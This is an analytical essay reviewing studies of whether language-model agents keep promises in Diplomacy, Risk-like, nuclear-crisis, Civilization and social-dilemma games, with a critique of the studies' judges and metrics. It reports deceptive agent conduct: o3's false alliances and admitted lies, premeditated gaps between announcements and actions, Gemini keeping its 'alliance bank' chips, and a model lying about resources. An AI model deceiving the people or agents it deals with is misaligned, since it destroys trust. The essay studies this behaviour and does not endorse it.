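Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how much each promise would restrict them, so they readily promise neutrality, which is easy to keep, and break the most restrictive promises. Much of this pattern has a simpler explanation. Almost any set of orders keeps a promise to stay out of a war, whereas a promise of support requires one particular order. An agent that ordered all its units to hold would keep every promise of neutrality and break every promise of support without considering any of them. Many of the smaller models did order holds more than half the time.

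The differences between models are harder to explain this way. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke promises of joint attacks about equally often, but Kimi K2 broke almost half of its defensive promises and Gemini fewer than a fifth. Breaking a non-aggression pact normally takes a legal attack order, which a model is unlikely to write by accident, though it may write one after forgetting the pact. Kimi K2 also promised joint attacks more often, but this accounts for little of the gap in overall break rates. If it had made the four types of promise in the same proportions as Gemini, its overall rate would still have been about 48%.

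### Whether "betrayal" is the right word

Duffy and colleagues call these figures betrayal rates, but their judges applied a much looser test than the normal meaning of betrayal, which is knowingly letting down someone who relied on your word. The first judge is told to count "Let's..." and "We should..." as promises, along with conditional offers. The second judge can answer only "kept" or "broken", so it can't record that a condition was never met, that the promise isn't due yet, or that the partner released France from it. For each broken promise, it then picks an explanation from pressure, opportunism, long-term strategy and chaos, with no option for an honest mistake.

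The second judge also doesn't see the diary, where France has just written whether it intends to keep the agreement. Comparing the diary with the orders would help to distinguish planned breaches of agreements from failed attempts to keep them. Without that comparison, "break rate" is the better term.

Failed attempts were probably common, because the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. Supporting an ally is particularly difficult because the order prompt lists the moves open to each unit and the ways the player's own units can support one another, but not the ways they can support other powers' units. The agent has to work those out from the map and write them in the correct notation. Duffy and colleagues found that models rarely used support orders and that many of those they wrote were invalid. Some legal support orders also had no effect, which can happen when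 the other player doesn't make the supported move.

### How far errors could move the rates

Invalid orders alone wouldn't explain the results if support orders failed at the average rate of 14%. Mistral-Small kept 24% of its promises of support. At that failure rate, it would have tried to keep about 28%, and the break rate would fall only from 76% to 72%. But the average covers all orders, including holds, which are easy to write, so support orders may fail more often. If half of its attempts to support an ally failed, it would have tried to keep 48% of its promises.

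The judges' reliability is harder to assess. Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o at three settings for randomness on 50 messages. The runs agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, which they describe as moderate. Kappa discounts the agreement that judges would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. An observed agreement of 0.84 and a kappa of 0.5 imply that $p_e$ was 0.68, which two judges would reach by chance if both gave the same label to about 80% of the messages. Kappa tends to be low when labels are this lopsided, so *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* uses another statistic, Gwet's AC1. The GPT-4o runs would score about 0.76 on it.

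So the judge was more consistent than a kappa of 0.5 suggests. However, three runs of one model can share the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right. Human judges aren't a perfect standard either. In the study that used AC1, three experts labeled 128 Diplomacy messages for tactics such as reasoning and reassurance, and their agreement was only 0.68.

If errors were independent between runs, each run would have to be wrong about 9% of the time to produce 84% agreement. Random errors of that size hardly change a break rate near 50%, because promises wrongly marked as broken and promises wrongly marked as kept cancel out. They distort rates near 0% or 100% more, so Gemini's measured break rate of 10.4% for neutrality could reflect a true rate of about 2%.

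Errors distort the results more when they all go in one direction. In the assumptions below, the 9% comes from the judges' agreement and the one in ten comes from the middle of the range for invalid orders. The other assumptions are illustrative.

| Assumption | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rates as reported | 35% | 51% |
| The judge is wrong 9% of the time, in either direction | 32% | 51% |
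| One in ten attempts to keep a promise failed through an invalid order | 28% | 46% |
| A quarter of the "promises" were mere suggestions, and the judge marked 75% of those as broken | 22% | 43% |
| The judge marked one in five kept promises as broken | 19% | 39% |

Errors of this kind are plausible. When experts checked the program that Wongkamjan and colleagues used on Cicero's games, they found that only about half of the breaches it had flagged were real. Together, the last three corrections would reduce Kimi K2's rate to about 21% and Gemini's to below zero, so they can't all be right for Gemini. The true rates could therefore be tens of points lower than the published ones. The ranking of Kimi K2 above Gemini is more reliable, because only errors that affected the two models very differently would reverse it.

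### Older promises in Diplomacy

The case studies in *Democratizing Diplomacy* include one agreement that was more than a turn old when it failed. In fall 1906 Kimi K2, playing France, told Italy, played by Devstral-Small, to pull back two armies or face invasion. In return, France offered peace and talks about a demilitarized zone in the Alps. Italy complied. In spring 1908, three turns after the deal, France wrote in its diary that its army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy, and then invaded.

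Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi K2 treated agreements with weaker players as temporary conveniences. That may be right, but the diary passage they quote doesn't mention the agreement. It shows that France planned the attack, but France may have forgotten the agreement by then. France had also never said how long the peace would last.

Kimi K2 fared worse when it was the weaker player. In fall 1903, as Turkey, it agreed to give up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire with Russia, played by OpenAI's o3. On the next turn Russia took Constantinople and also moved to capture Ankara. This fits the prediction that a truce is in danger when one side can't retaliate. Here, agreeing to give up Constantinople left Turkey too weak to retaliate.

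Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* (2025) describes o3 maintaining false alliances for dozens of turns before attacking. In one game it played Italy and gave different players conflicting accounts for more than 40 game years, assuring Germany of its friendship while arranging Germany's downfall. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy*, citing Duffy, reports that o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany. In another episode, o3 persuaded Anthropic's Claude to change sides in the hope of a four-way draw, then eliminated it. Every reports that Claude models kept preferring peace, even when it meant certain defeat.

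The diary entry is good evidence that o3 misled Germany on purpose. It is weaker evidence about whether agents keep old promises, because o3 seems never to have meant the alliance. Each reassurance was false when o3 gave it, so the alliance could end in an attack without anything changing over 40 years. If the account is accurate, the episode shows that an agent can pass for a faithful ally for dozens of turns, just as a selfish player in a repeated game cooperates until defecting is to its advantage.

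We also can't tell how typical these stories are, because a company picked them out of dozens of games to publicize a launch. The break-rate analysis covered neither o3 nor any Claude model, so we can't use it to check them.

One of Duffy and colleagues' experiments hints that agreements restrained o3 somewhat. When the players couldn't send messages, o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points. When they could, its lead was 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies, but sending messages may simply have helped Kimi K2.

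They also tested how easily a player can repair a relationship. In a position where every other power considered Turkey an enemy, models playing Turkey had one round of talks to improve relations. Sincere apologies and lies both worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, though even lies succeeded only 11% of the time. Mistral-Small played all the powers that Turkey had to persuade, and other models may be easier or harder to persuade.

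### Deals in a simpler war game

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, used a game similar to Risk in which promises are much easier to carry out. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to control two particular regions. The first to achieve their objective wins. Players see only the territories they own or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private negotiation of up to eight messages, but the rules don't enforce any agreement they reach.

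A player can also place up to two armies per turn on an opponent's territory. To keep a promise of support, an agent only has to pick this action from a menu and name a territory and a number. Its prompt includes the game's history from turn 1, with the text of its negotiations and its private reasons for its actions. This should make it less likely than the agents in AI Diplomacy to bungle or forget a promise.

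The researchers ran 1,136 games. In 82 of them, one person played against three agents. The researchers then replayed the starting positions of those games with agents only. GPT-5.2 extracted the agreements from each negotiation, and a program compared them with what the players did afterwards. People followed through on 65.4% of their agreements, compared with 70.2% for a mixture of six models and 77.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest of the six.

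O'Neill and colleagues found people significantly less reliable than Gemini 3.1 Pro. They describe the agents in general the same way, but the gap between people and the mixture of models could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Gemini's lead also has possible explanations other than reliability. Its games lasted 5.2 rounds on average, compared with 7.0 for games with people, so its pacts had less time to fail. It also promised support more often than people did (0.52 times per deal, compared with 0.06), and handing over two armies may be easier than refraining from attack for the rest of the game.

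The interval depends on the wording of each agreement. GPT-5.2 labeled promised actions as due this turn, next turn, when possible, or at no specified time. "Next turn" could mean two turns ahead for the player who hadn't opened the negotiation, so promises for a specific turn fell due within about two of a player's own turns. O'Neill and colleagues don't state how long the program kept checking open-ended promises, including pacts with no end date.

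A follow-through rate of 70% would mean that a pact had about a 93% chance of surviving each round if the program followed it for five rounds, but only a 70% chance if the program checked a single round. Either way, few agreements can have lasted very long, because the mixed-model games averaged only about eight rounds.

O'Neill and colleagues describe one much longer relationship. On turn 3, Yellow hid from Blue that their secret objectives conflicted, then allied with both Blue and Green. On turn 6, it betrayed Green by persuading Blue to attack. Blue later turned against Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue on turn 7, had restored the alliance by turn 14, and continued to draw on Blue's support. On turn 17, it attacked Blue and won the game.

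The story covers 14 turns, but the alliance that Yellow broke at the end was only about three turns old in its latest form. The story also shows why easy forgiveness is a problem for anyone who wants to deter cheating. Yellow's forgiveness was false, but it still brought Blue back into an alliance. Blue could not punish Yellow for breaking that alliance because the game was over.

In another set of games, O'Neill and colleagues added one piece of strategic advice to an agent's prompt and left its opponents unchanged. They measured deception by having an LLM judge compare the agent's messages with its private reasons to find lies and bad-faith omissions.

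| Advice in the prompt | Games won | Follow-through rate | Negotiations with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| Use deception when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |
| Propose deals that favor yourself | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Ask others for support | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |

Agents advised to deceive won about 50% more games. Their deception quadrupled while their follow-through rate fell by only eight points, so most of the additional deception must have consisted of something other than broken promises. An agent can hide its objective, as Yellow did, and still carry out the deal. The extra wins are therefore weak evidence that breaking promises helps an agent win. Agents that simply asked for more support won almost as often as those advised to deceive, and kept their promises about as often as before. Gemini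 3.1 Pro had an above-average follow-through rate even though it deceived in more negotiations than the mixture of models did (31.2%, compared with 20.2%).

Agents with a single partner kept the most promises. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that dealing repeatedly with the same partner makes agents more reliable. But the advice was also to return to that partner every turn "regardless of circumstances", which amounts to an instruction to be loyal. Players who talk every turn also keep renewing their agreements, so few agreements become old. The result could therefore come from reputation, obedience or frequent reminders. Loyalty didn't help the agents win, although the drop from 22.2% to 16.7% could be chance.

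### Stakes, deadlines and accidents

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and secretly chose a real one, from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The announcements covered only that turn's action and weren't agreements. They matched the real actions about 70% of the time, with 72 to 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini.

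Claude kept to its announcements less often as the crisis escalated, a change that the averages obscure. When the stakes were low, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once the crisis reached the nuclear stage, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced (70% in the middle of the escalation ladder and 60% near the top). A test that ended before the crisis became serious would have made Claude look much more reliable.

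Deadlines also affected how GPT-5.2 played. It won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one, because it escalated far more readily as time ran out. This resembles the late breaches that theory predicts when players know which round is last. However, each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so differences between scenarios may explain part of the change.

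In one of these games, anyone who compared only GPT-5.2's announcement with the result would have counted a truthful announcement as a lie. GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint for 18 turns, and on turn 18 it announced an action at level 350 on the ladder but took one at level 80. On turn 19 it announced level 725, an expanded nuclear campaign, and chose that level. A random accident, which the simulation includes to represent technical failures and unauthorized actions, then raised the attack to level 1,000, all-out nuclear war. Payne presents this as the moment when GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, although GPT-5.2 had not chosen to go beyond what it announced.

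### When the rules demand betrayal, or prevent it

So Long Sucker is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players have to form alliances to survive and can win only by eventually betraying an ally. An independent developer had language models play it as a hobby project and describes the results in *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*. The longest games lasted about 55 turns.

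Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and return them once the board was clear. It later declared the bank closed and kept the chips. This is a deferred promise, due only when a condition is met many turns later, but the developer didn't measure how many such promises the models made or kept, or how long the promises had to last. The developer does report that models used the phrase "as promised" 1,000 times in games against people, and treats this as a sign of manipulation, though an agent that had just kept its word might use the same phrase.

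The win rates are also uncertain. In the longest games between AIs, the page reports a 70% win rate for Gemini and 20% for GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, from a set of 146 games of all lengths. The developer's first write-up reported 90% and 10%, from a set of 162 games. In both versions, Gemini did far better in long games than in short ones, where it won only 9%. Neither version shows how much of that success came from broken promises. Against people, the models lost 88.4% of the 605 completed games. When Gemini played against three copies of itself, it did not use the bank and took turns with them instead.

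*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), by contrast, makes agreements binding. Two models try to destroy each other's base, usually within 16 to 23 turns. A ceasefire forbids conventional attacks for three turns, but either side can still launch a nuclear weapon at a higher price. A peace agreement ends the match immediately in a draw.

In 54 matches, the models accepted only 3 of 46 ceasefire offers and 1 of 14 peace offers. Ricci argues that it makes sense to refuse a ceasefire, which gives the opponent three quiet turns to finish building its weapon. Because these agreements are binding, they can't show whether a model keeps its word.

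In the only peace offer that succeeded, DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed a draw and claimed to have the 25 units of uranium it needed for a launch, though it had 24. Its opponent, GLM 5.2, believed the claim and accepted. GLM 5.2 had to trust DeepSeek's claim about its current uranium, but not any promise about what it would do later.

Each turn, the models receive the last 40 entries of the diplomatic record, which covers most or all of an average match, so memory would not have been much of an obstacle in this game. If the game's binding promises were made non-binding, the same design could test fairly well whether models keep old agreements.

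### Hundreds of turns of Civilization

The longest games come from Civilization, a series of computer games in which players build empires over hundreds of turns and can make treaties, trade and fight. Two different benchmarks from 2026 are called CivBench, and neither measures whether agents keep treaties.

In *CivBench*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran 307 eight-player games of Civilization V with seven language models. Each model sets its empire's overall strategy, and the game's built-in AI carries it out. In diplomacy, the model adjusts how friendly its empire should be toward each rival, on a scale from -100 to 100, along with 26 settings for its diplomatic character. If the empire broke a treaty, we couldn't easily tell whether the model or the built-in AI was responsible. Chen and colleagues report a measure of "strategic commitment", but it concerns how consistently a model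 pursues one route to victory.

In the other benchmark, *CivBench* (2026), agents play Civilization VI directly through 76 software tools, for more than 300 turns per game. *CivBench* measured how often agents carried out the commitments in their own written plans within the next ten turns. The rate ranged from 48.2% to 65.8%, depending on the model. Not every unkept commitment is a failure, because these are commitments to themselves and an agent is free to drop its own plan when the situation changes. But since there is no partner to cheat, an agent that dropped a plan that still made sense probably did so because of a lapse, and similar lapses could account for some of the broken promises in games with partners.

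A simpler instruction gives clearer evidence of lapses. The researchers told the agents to check every 20 turns how close each player was to victory. Checking takes almost no effort and gives an agent no reason to cheat. The agents checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 7 of the 20 defeats that a check could have detected in advance, they hadn't checked during the last 20 turns.

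## Repeated social dilemmas

Broken promises are hard to interpret in war games. An order can fail by accident, an LLM judge can misread a message, and a victim can lose the armies it needs to retaliate. Social dilemmas avoid most of these problems. Each agent picks from a short list of actions, the rules fix the payoff for every combination, and a program can compare an announcement with an action without an LLM judge. However, none of the experiments tests whether agents keep promises over many rounds. Those that include promises check them within the same round, and the one that runs for hundreds of rounds doesn't let the agents talk.

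### Announcing one action and choosing another

Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, an agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do, what it would say and how it would react to the others. The agents then announced their intended actions one after another, so later speakers knew what earlier ones had said. Finally, each agent chose its real action in private. After every round, the agents rated each other's trustworthiness. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and each developer has since released a newer one.

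Each agent made its final choice in the same round as its announcement, and the prompt for that choice repeated the announcement. If an agent broke its promise, forgetting couldn't have been the reason.

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds only $1.20 to their share of the bill, so each diner does better by ordering it, whatever the others do. But if everyone orders it, each diner comes out $2 ahead, instead of the $3 they would gain if everyone ordered the cheap dish. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets nothing and everyone else gets $1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses $5.

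These are the break rates when all five agents were copies of the same model:

| Announcements broken | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar (worth visiting only if fewer than half go) | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons (overfishing leaves everyone with nothing) | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
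| Public Goods (a shared pool that rewards free-riding) | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link (rewards depend on the lowest effort) | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

A model's break rate in one game doesn't reliably predict its break rate in another. Claude kept all of its announcements in Weakest Link but broke 61.9% of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The perfect record is less impressive because Claude's agents had nothing to gain by breaking their announcements in Weakest Link. They all made the maximum effort of 5, and an agent that then dropped to 4 would have reduced its own payoff from 5 to 4. An agent in a strategy game similarly has nothing to gain by breaking a truce with a neighbor whose border is too well defended to attack.

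Break rates also changed quickly from round to round. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke 100% of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% for the rest of the game. Its agents became more honest about their orders but no more cooperative. In the first round, they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. After that, most of them announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Claude's average payoff stayed at $2 throughout, which is what diners get when they all order the expensive dish.

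In the Public Goods game, payoffs have to be read alongside break rates, because GPT-5.2 and Claude both became more honest but only Claude also became more cooperative. Each agent has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half before the agents share it equally. The average payoff is therefore 5 plus half the average contribution. Over ten rounds, GPT-5.2's break rate fell from 97% to 5% and Claude's from 100% to 8%. GPT-5.2's average payoff ended at 5.03, so its agents had almost stopped contributing, and they mostly said in advance that they would contribute little or nothing. Claude's rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its agents went from contributing nothing to contributing about two tokens each.

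GPT-5.2 became less reliable in the Volunteer's Dilemma. It broke 10% of its announcements in the first round, 38% in the sixth and 33% in the last. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to free-ride on agents who were willing to volunteer. If so, it gained nothing, because the other agents were copies that had learned the same thing. The average payoff fell from −$0.12 in the first round to −$1.53 in the last. Claude did even worse in the first round, when nobody volunteered in any of its 20 games, although the break rate of 60% implies that about three of the five agents had said they would.

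### Breaks that were already in the plan

Shi and colleagues call a break premeditated if the action the agent announced differed from the one in its private plan. In the Diner's Dilemma, nearly all of GPT-5.2's and Llama's breaks were premeditated. Across all 18 combinations of model and game, the share was about 79%.

The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% of its breaks were already in the plan. Its agents usually announced what they had planned, then changed their decision after reading the other announcements. This makes some sense in this game, because an agent that has offered to volunteer can get a higher payoff by withdrawing if another agent has also offered. But if every volunteer withdraws for this reason, nobody volunteers.

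Agents also made deceptive plans that they didn't carry out. In El Farol Bar, Claude planned to announce one thing and do another in 49% of cases, but in almost half of those cases it did what it had announced. A deceptive plan is therefore weaker evidence of what an agent will do than the Diner's Dilemma alone would suggest.

The prompts probably raised the share of premeditated breaks. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two might differ. The instructions also told agents to maximize their own outcome, and the final prompt repeated the private plan, which may have encouraged them to follow it. The results are good evidence that these models can break their word on purpose when the setup encourages it, but much weaker evidence of how often they would plan to do so without being asked for a plan.

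### When a broken announcement does no harm

Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma but earned an average of $2.99, almost the $3 that full cooperation pays. Its agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same break rate, but it announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so everyone got $2. Break rates alone would not have shown this difference between the two models.

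It's doubtful that Llama's agents broke a promise, since nobody at the table wanted the others to order the expensive dish. Similarly, if Blue announces an attack on Red and then doesn't attack, Red has no grounds for complaint. Most measures of promise-breaking, including this one, count any difference between words and actions, so they also count unfulfilled threats as broken commitments.

Announcements like Llama's can still do damage by making it harder to trust what anyone says. Llama's agents gave each other an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, where 1 means that the other player "will definitely defect/lie", although they treated each other about as well as the game allowed. In El Farol Bar, they repeatedly said they would go and then stayed home, so their average payoff was almost zero. If they could have believed each other, two of them could have gone each time and earned $10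 apiece.

### Groups that mix models

Shi and colleagues also placed one agent in a group with four copies of a different model. In the Diner's Dilemma, some of these lone agents did much better or worse than the rest of their group:

| Lone agent (announcing first) | Other four agents | Lone agent's average payoff | Others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | $0.82 | $2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | $0.02 | $2.62 |
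| Claude | GPT-5.2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | $4.15 | $2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | $5.99 | $1.95 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The lone Llama did worse when it announced last, knowing everything the others had said. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts its own choice to it, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk.

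The lone Llama did lose money, but its losses don't require this explanation. When four diners always order the expensive dish, the fifth loses $3.80 each time it orders the cheap one. Llama's payoffs match what we would expect if it ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Any agent that ordered the cheap dish that often, with partners who never did, would have lost the same amounts however it interpreted their announcements.

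Some results also fit the explanation poorly. In groups made up only of Llamas, each agent heard the others announce the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, whereas an agent that matched its choices to the announcements would have ordered the expensive one. Claude's choices agreed with the lone Llama's announcements 80% of the time, while Llama's choices agreed with Claude's announcements only 55% of the time. When two Llamas played with three copies of GPT-5.2, the Llamas earned $4.38 and the GPT-5.2 copies earned $1.53.

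A gap in earnings doesn't always mean that one agent exploited another. The largest gap in the study came in El Farol Bar, where a lone Claude announcing last earned $8.55 a round while the four Llamas earned $0.04. The Llamas lost almost nothing to Claude, because they stayed at home just as they did when they played among themselves, which left Claude with the bar to itself.

### Breaking promises without mentioning them

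Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly the same team, tested one-round versions of the same six games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. They used nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt stated what the model and the other players had publicly announced, so the models didn't write their own announcements, and then asked for the model's real action and a brief reason. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases.

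That figure depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose. They tested every possible combination of announcements, including many that sensible players would never make. In Weakest Link, for example, an agent's payoff is three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If the agent has announced an effort of 5 and another player has announced 0, keeping its word lowers its payoff by 10 and helps nobody. Almost any reasonable partner would release it from that promise, so breaking it is poor evidence of dishonesty.

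The models broke their word 72.9% of the time when doing so would benefit them without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would benefit them at the group's expense. The second rate is still high for promises that other players might rely on.

Shi and colleagues argue that models which break promises assigned to them would probably break their own too. But the students in Vanberg's experiment were more likely to keep a promise they had made themselves than one made by another student. If models resemble people in this respect, the one-shot figure overstates how often they would break their own promises. We don't know whether they do, and the models in the repeated games broke many announcements they had written themselves.

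In the one-shot study, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the reasons given for 20,428 broken promises and score them from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic reasoning about the break, such as noting that nobody could observe it). Most scores were low for most of the models. The researchers describe this as unreflective payoff optimization rather than deliberate deception. That seems hard to reconcile with the repeated games, where most breaks were already in the agent's private plan.

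Differences in the prompts explain much of the conflict between the two studies. In the repeated games, each agent had to state both an action and an announcement before it spoke, so any difference between them was on record. The break counted as premeditated even if the agent never commented on the difference. In the one-shot games, the announcement was already fixed, and the agent had to give only an action and a brief reason. It could say that it chose the action with the highest payoff and never mention the announcement, even if it had taken the announcement into account.

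The studies also used different models, which may explain part of the difference. But both results could easily be true of the same model. It might plan a deception when asked to plan, and otherwise choose the action with the highest payoff without giving its promise much weight. The planned breaks are deliberate, but the unmentioned ones could be lapses, even though the promise was in the prompt. A brief written reason can't show which they were. A better test would vary how prominently the prompt displays the promise and measure whether the break rate changes.

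### What happens when agents remember more

In the games discussed so far, the agents could see their promises. In a long game, they depend on a record of earlier rounds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer record often makes agents less cooperative.

Liu and colleagues had copies of the same model play one of four social dilemmas together for up to 500 rounds. The agents couldn't send messages, so the study measures cooperation, not whether agents keep agreements. The researchers tested seven open models and varied the history length from 0 to 80 rounds, with three runs for each setting. They told the agents there was a 99% chance of another round with the same partner.

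In theory, cooperation should rise as soon as the agents can see some history, and there is no obvious reason for it to fall again when they see more. An agent that can't see any past rounds can't reward or punish its partner, so it has little reason to cooperate, but seeing even one round lets it respond to what its partner last did. The chance of another round is also 99%, well above the minimum needed to make cooperation worthwhile, which is at most about 63% in these games.

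Cooperation did rise at first. Then, in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, it fell. The table gives a selection:

| Share of choices that were cooperative | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
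| Llama 3.3 70B, Trust Game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Public Goods | 3.8% | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Trust Game | 5.3% | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |

Sixteen of the 18 declines were larger than ten points, and several models went from cooperating most of the time to almost never doing so. Other declines were small. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the Trust Game fell by three points between history lengths of 2 and 80. Larger size did not reliably prevent a decline. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model in the study, cooperated perfectly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its cooperation collapsed in the other three games.

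Liu and colleagues describe the 10 combinations without a decline as immune, which may be too strong. In several of them, including GPT-OSS-120B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated in every round at every history length from 1 to 80, so even the longer histories contained no defections to react to. These models may tend to cooperate from the start, but the main experiment doesn't test whether they would forgive a partner that had defected.

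### Why a longer record can hurt

The most likely reason for the decline is that a long record preserves every defection. Suppose two agents try to cooperate but each defects by mistake in 1% of rounds. An agent that sees the past two rounds has about a 4% chance of finding a defection, while one that sees 80 rounds has about an 80% chance. An agent that retaliates whenever it finds a defection will therefore usually have a reason to retaliate in the longer record, and its retaliation then enters the record that its partner reads. Some models seem this unforgiving. According to Shi and colleagues, Akata and colleagues had found that GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after a single bad experience.

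Liu and colleagues tested this explanation in the Trust Game by replacing the oldest 78 rounds of an 80-round history with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, and the recovery shrank as they put more of the real rounds back. The prompt covered 80 rounds throughout, so its length alone can't have caused the collapse, and the content of the history mattered.

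The agents may still have read the record correctly. An agent whose partner has defected in most of the past 80 rounds has good reason to expect more defection, and defecting in return may be its best choice. If the agents made a mistake, it was earlier, when a few defections led to lasting mutual defection.

Another experiment paired an agent that saw 2 rounds of history with one that saw 80. When both agents were copies of Llama 4 Scout playing the Trust Game, the one with the short history cooperated 32% of the time and the other only 4%. All five models in this experiment showed the same pattern, so a longer history seems to make an agent less cooperative even when its partner is fairly forgiving. This hurts the forgiving agent, which keeps offering cooperation to a partner that rarely returns it.

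Liu and colleagues also looked at the reasoning the agents wrote before each choice. With a longer history, GPT-OSS-20B used words such as "trust" and "mutual" less than half as often, while its use of words such as "betray" and "risk" hardly changed. They infer that the agents had stopped thinking about future benefits rather than become more suspicious. However, agents stuck in mutual defection have little cooperation to write about, so the change in vocabulary could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

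To investigate the cause, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperation, all from the Public Goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game, and from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma.

The effect is strikingly large, but it doesn't show that forward-looking reasoning caused it. Liu and colleagues selected the training examples for their style of reasoning and not for the final choice, yet 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model might simply have learned to cooperate. In the Traveler's Dilemma, at least, it can't just have learned to repeat a label, because the cooperative choice has a different label from the one in the training examples. But that game also had the least stable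 results, and at some history lengths between 12% and 25% of runs still collapsed. Training a model on equally cooperative examples that don't mention the future would help isolate the effect of the reasoning. It would also be useful to know how the fine-tuned model responds to a partner that cheats, since an agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit.

Removing the written reasoning altogether had mixed effects. These are the cooperation rates with 80 rounds of history:

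| | With written reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Trust Game | 6.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 8.0% | 85.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Traveler's Dilemma | 35.3% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 20.6% | 25.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Public Goods | 53.0% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize the large improvements without reasoning and conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse. Cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in 4 and the same in 7, though many of the differences were small. Reasoning often reduces cooperation in these games, but it can't be the only cause of the problem, because GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 96.8% with two rounds of history to 25.3% with 80 even when it wrote no reasoning.

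This creates a dilemma for an agent that has to keep a truce. With a short history, the truce soon drops out of the agent's prompt, but a history long enough to include it also includes every slight since then, and several of these models became much less cooperative with only 10 rounds of history. A separate record of agreements might avoid the problem by preserving the promise without the slights. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and their agents had no promises to record. An explicit truce might also make agents more forgiving than they were in games without one.

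### How models compare with people

Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which an excessively long memory also reduced cooperation between human players. Liu's team suggests that people normally avoid this because they forget details and keep only a rough impression of a partner, whereas a language model receives an exact transcript. This is plausible, but the two experiments used different games and ways of presenting the past, so they can't show whether models are more likely than people to keep retaliating for old defections.

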